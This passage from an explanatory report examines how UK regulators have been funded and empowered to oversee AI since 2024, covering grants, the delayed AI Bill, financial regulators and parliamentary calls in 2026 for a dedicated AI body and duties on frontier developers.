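The plans that ministers had requested could have supplied that evidence. The UK government listed 13 of them on 1 May 2024 and promised to review them as part of its wider work on AI regulation. It had asked 14 bodies for plans, but the list did not include one from the Office for Product Safety and Standards.

Ofcom had published its plan on 26 March. Ofcom said it now had over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI. Some had built AI tools, including one that puts invisible watermarks on images. It said it kept its capabilities under review but did not estimate how many specialists it would need, although DSIT had asked it to compare its current capability with its requirements. It also did not mention the cash cap that Dawes had warned about. A later Ofcom web page still gave a figure of around 60 AI experts.

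The plan listed synthetic media, including deepfakes, among its three main areas of risk. Ofcom was drafting codes on illegal content, studying ways to detect fakes and reminding broadcasters of their responsibilities. It did not ask for a power over lawful deepfakes. It said it would keep analysing possible gaps in its powers and remit and discuss them with the government where appropriate, much as Munby had described.

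Almost three months after ministers announced the £10 million, the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave a very different account. It published its update on 30 April, according to Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI EHRC's response to UK Government White Paper*. According to Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, the commission said it needed extra resources to take on the White Paper's principles alongside its existing work, and that the government had not yet provided any.

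The commission, too, had an interest in asking for money, but it identified specific work it would have to leave undone. It would work on AI in recruitment and on police use of facial recognition, and would take account of the principles in its planned enforcement, but it could not write dedicated guidance on them within its existing budget and commitments. This is a particular problem for Munby's argument to the committee that regulators mostly needed to issue guidance rather than gain new powers, because the regulator responsible for equality law could not afford to write that guidance.

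## What later evidence shows about funding, powers and a dedicated regulator

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the sector-led approach. It agreed with the committee that regulators needed the right skills and resources, and that Parliament should pass a law on the most powerful AI models. It has since given regulators small grants, but there is still no such law. In September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers called for a new regulator, which Clark's committee had not done. In November a committee of MPs proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

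### Money for regulators after the election

The government responded to all 62 of the committee's recommendations on 10 January 2025. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, quotes its commitment to ensuring that regulators have "the right expertise and resources" to make decisions about AI in their sectors. The government promised funding to boost regulators' AI capabilities, but Whittaker's summary gives no figure and mentions no decision on an industry levy.

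Before the election, an MP asked DSIT how much of the £10 million it had allocated. DSIT's answer, on the website Parallel Parliament, gave no figure. The department was still designing the fund, expected to launch it that summer, and planned to distribute the money over 2024/25 and 2025/26. There appears to be no later public account of how much regulators received or what they did with it.

A smaller fund appeared in the second of those years, from the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government had set up in October 2024 to help regulators clear obstacles to new technology. In September 2025, the UK government's press release *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability. A month later, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) put its AI Capability Fund at up to £3.6 million. This fund may be a reduced version of the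 £10 million, but none of the announcements connects the two. If it is, regulators got at most 36% of the original sum.

The new fund also had a different purpose from the money ministers offered in 2024, which was for tools to deal with AI's risks and opportunities. The Regulatory Innovation Office mainly wanted regulators to test whether AI could make them more productive, although some of its projects concern the oversight of AI.

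| Recipient | Project | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | Analysing air accident reports; trying out AI assistants and simulators for drone approvals | Using AI in its own work |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | A tool to speed up funding for infrastructure projects | Using AI in its own work |
| DRCF | An online library of digital rules | Advising businesses |
| ICO | Groundwork for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies | Overseeing AI |
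| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Supervised trials of AI in nuclear installations | Overseeing AI |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for off-road self-driving vehicles | Overseeing AI |

The nuclear project comes closest to what Clark's committee wanted. The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 to examine uses of AI such as reading X-rays of welds and sorting radioactive waste, according to its *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025). Its staff could learn how such systems fail before operators came to depend on them, but the project ran for only seven months. The largest award with a published figure, £800,000, went to the DRCF for its library (DRCF, 2025). The library may help companies find the rules, but it does not give any regulator more staff to enforce them.

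The Regulatory Innovation Office did not name the Equality and Human Rights Commission among the recipients of its funding, although the commission had said in 2024 that it could not afford to write guidance on the AI principles. The trade body techUK, whose members include many of the companies that would be regulated, had said that the plans of the commission and the medicines regulator showed "a desperate need for additional resources". The medicines regulator did get money from the office, partly for AI tools to help its experts assess clinical trials and licence applications. These tools could free staff for other work, and regulators may learn something about AI by using them, but they are an indirect way to pay for the supervision of other people's systems.

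The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, also counts the £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund as help for regulators to develop AI capability. This overstates the fund's contribution, because the money was also open to local authorities, and the projects included a guide to sensors for social landlords in Glasgow and a fire safety app for the London Fire Brigade. The report also lists £11 million for companies developing ways to check AI systems, three times the size of the AI Capability Fund, and £240 million for the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute's money covers a whole Spending Review period, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to show ministers' priorities.

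The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended that ministers fund regulators to scale up their AI capabilities, and described some of the needs as urgent. The government agreed, and promised that before the 2025 Spending Review each department would work out what its regulators needed and DSIT would assess the answers with the Treasury's help. This exercise could have settled how much regulators needed, a costing that neither Clark's committee nor Donelan had. When ministers described regulators' funding a year later, they mentioned the two funds but no findings from the exercise.

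On 28 January 2026 DSIT wrote to 19 regulators asking for new plans on how they would enable safe AI-powered innovation, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2024 letters had invited regulators to compare their capability with what they needed. The new request gives a regulator less reason to report a shortage of staff.

A week later, on 4 February, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held a hearing on whether regulators had the resources, expertise and powers to protect people from harms caused by AI. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, stressed the need for resources, which Computer Weekly reported under the headline *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The commission was still making its complaint of April 2024 after a change of government and two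 rounds of grants. It was not among the four regulators that Clark's committee questioned in 2023, so her evidence does not show that Ofcom or the FCA had changed their minds.

### The gap analysis and the missing bill

Neither the Conservative nor the Labour government appears to have published the regulatory gap analysis or announced that officials had finished it. According to Whittaker, the government's January 2025 reply answered the request for publication by referring to funding and the Regulatory Innovation Office. Another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, reports that the government was confident "existing expert regulators" were best placed to apply rules to uses of AI.

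Officials may well have continued the private conversations with regulators that Munby described in 2023, but a new minister or official has no agreed list of gaps to start from.

In the King's Speech of July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models, a separate problem from regulators' funding and powers. It repeated the promise to the committee in January 2025. Wiggin quotes its description of "highly targeted" legislation for a "handful of companies", and A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the law would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Whittaker expected a consultation that spring. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that no AI Bill had appeared by September 2026.

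Such a bill would have done little to close the regulatory gaps Clark described, even if ministers had passed it on time. Rules for a few developers would not have given the CMA wider powers to examine a shop's pricing algorithm, or given AI in recruitment a regulator. The delay matters more for the institute, which still needs companies' consent to test their models.

Ministers have acknowledged at least one gap in existing law by announcing that they would bring AI chatbots within the scope of the Online Safety Act. The FCA welcomed this step in a reply to MPs, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a financial law blog. The announcement qualifies Dawes's confidence in Ofcom's technology-neutral duties, because if ministers had to extend the act, its wording did not already cover all chatbots. A gap analysis in 2024 might have found this omission, but it might also have missed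 it because chatbots have changed so much since then.

### Financial services as a test case

The financial regulators offer some of the best evidence for Clark's view that existing bodies can govern AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on whether these regulators were doing enough about AI, and accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank rejected the accusation in a reply that the committee published on 16 April.

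According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank cited its 2023 principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models. These apply to any technology, but the Bank had deliberately included points relevant to AI and planned to build on them in 2026. Its supervisors had made AI adoption a priority for the year. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when many might act alike and make a market crisis worse. The FCA again relied on its consumer duty and its rules for senior managers, and pointed to a scheme that gives firms data and computing power to experiment with AI.

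Regulation Tomorrow's summary gives no sign that either regulator asked for more money or new powers. Both already supervise the firms that use AI, and the FCA can recover its costs from them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has neither advantage, so success in finance is weak evidence of how the approach works for equality law.

Finance also provides an example of a power going unused. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if many financial firms depend on it, which puts its services to those firms under the financial regulators' direct oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted ministers to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence, but it expected to make its first decisions that year.

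Designation would partly answer the Lords' concern about regulators' reach over the companies that build AI models. But the regime is aimed at threats to the financial system, so a customer who gets bad advice from one bank's chatbot would probably still have to rely on the rules that bind the bank.

Outside finance, progress has been uneven. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of ten regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes recent work by the ICO on AI agents but finds other regulators slower to take account of developments in the technology.

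### The Joint Committee on Human Rights and a single AI body

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law and regulators could not adequately protect people from AI. It had taken evidence at ten hearings, including from regulators and the AI minister. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the many regulators involved.

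Its main objection was that UK law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so responsibility falls on the employer, police force or bank that deploys it. The members thought developers were often better able to prevent harm, yet had too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. Regulators could not test systems before release or block those that posed unacceptable risks.

The committee made 20 recommendations, centred on a dedicated AI Bill. Its main proposals were:

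- obligations that become stricter as the risk of a system rises
- a ban on some uses, including "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data"
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- a duty on every company in the supply chain to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, according to its role
- a single independent AI oversight body, established by law

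The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the new body should monitor AI harms and be the central point of contact for people with concerns. The committee said the body should also be able to write codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing.

More money alone could not achieve some of this. Even with double the budget, the ICO could not stop a company releasing a hiring tool that nobody had tested. A central contact would help a rejected job applicant who does not know whether to complain about data protection or discrimination. But Parliament could give existing regulators powers to test and block systems without creating a new body, much as the Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed in 2024. The case for a single body depends more on coordination and on the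 fields that no regulator covers.

In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that regulators were "already collaborating extensively", including through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The forum still has only four members, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission is not one of them.

### Regulating the developers of the most capable models

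The Human Rights Committee also wanted to prohibit very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm and escape human control. This raises the question of whether anyone should be able to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model, which is not the job of any sector regulator. Clark's committee instead asked whether a regulator such as the FCA could supervise a bank that uses AI.

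The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the issue on 18 November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The committee pointed out that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator". Because developers cooperate voluntarily, the institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about an incident or get a company to act when they disagree about safety.

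The committee identified ten gaps. The state has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report serious incidents. The committee also found weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers.

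Munby told Clark's committee that the government would act on gaps officials could clearly identify. MPs have now published ten such gaps, but these concern developers rather than the regulators she was discussing.

The committee proposed five measures to be used together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

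Without international agreement, any British law on frontier developers would have limited reach. As the committee acknowledged, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could restrict what these firms sell in the UK, but it would have far less influence over what they do in their laboratories. Models with openly published weights are even harder to control, because anyone can download and run them.

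### Would a new regulator waste existing expertise?

The government's reply to calls for a single regulator has changed little since Donelan warned of duplication in 2023. In the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer on the merits of an independent AI regulator, DSIT said expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A techUK witness had made a similar case to a parliamentary committee in 2023. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the witness said sector regulators understood the existing rules and how companies in their field applied the technology, but warned that their expertise and capacity varied.

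Health care shows why that knowledge matters. Some doctors use AI to take notes during appointments. If the software also suggests a diagnosis, it may become a medical device, and the medicines regulator is running trials to clarify where that line falls. To make the same judgement, an AI regulator would have to hire people who understand clinical practice or ask the medicines regulator. A general system of advance approval could also make a manufacturer seek permission twice for one product.

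The objection would be weaker against a regulator that covered only frontier developers. Ofgem and the FCA have no established expertise in whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it would duplicate little of their work. The relevant experts work at the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its recruitment suggests that the state can attract such people when it has enough money and a clear mission. A new regulator might compete with the institute for staff, while turning the institute into a regulator could make companies less willing to share information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to protect the institute's access to talent and the voluntary cooperation its work has relied on.

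For uses of AI, a central body could coordinate sector regulators and cover the fields they miss, while medical devices and banking stay with their current regulators. Its effect would depend greatly on its mandate. Birketts' *A crucial asymmetric bet* (2025) notes that the 2025 action plan also suggested a central body, but one with a "higher risk tolerance" and a mandate to promote innovation. Such a body might coordinate regulators well but do little for someone harmed by an AI system.

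It is now less clear who would take these decisions. DSIT, which had promised to assess regulators' needs, ceased to exist in July 2026 under a new prime minister. Narayan stayed on as AI minister, with a right to attend cabinet, but divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government had two months, until 14 November, to answer the Human Rights Committee's report, but the committee's page for the report shows no reply. The government's answer on frontier AI is due in mid-January 2027 on the usual timetable.
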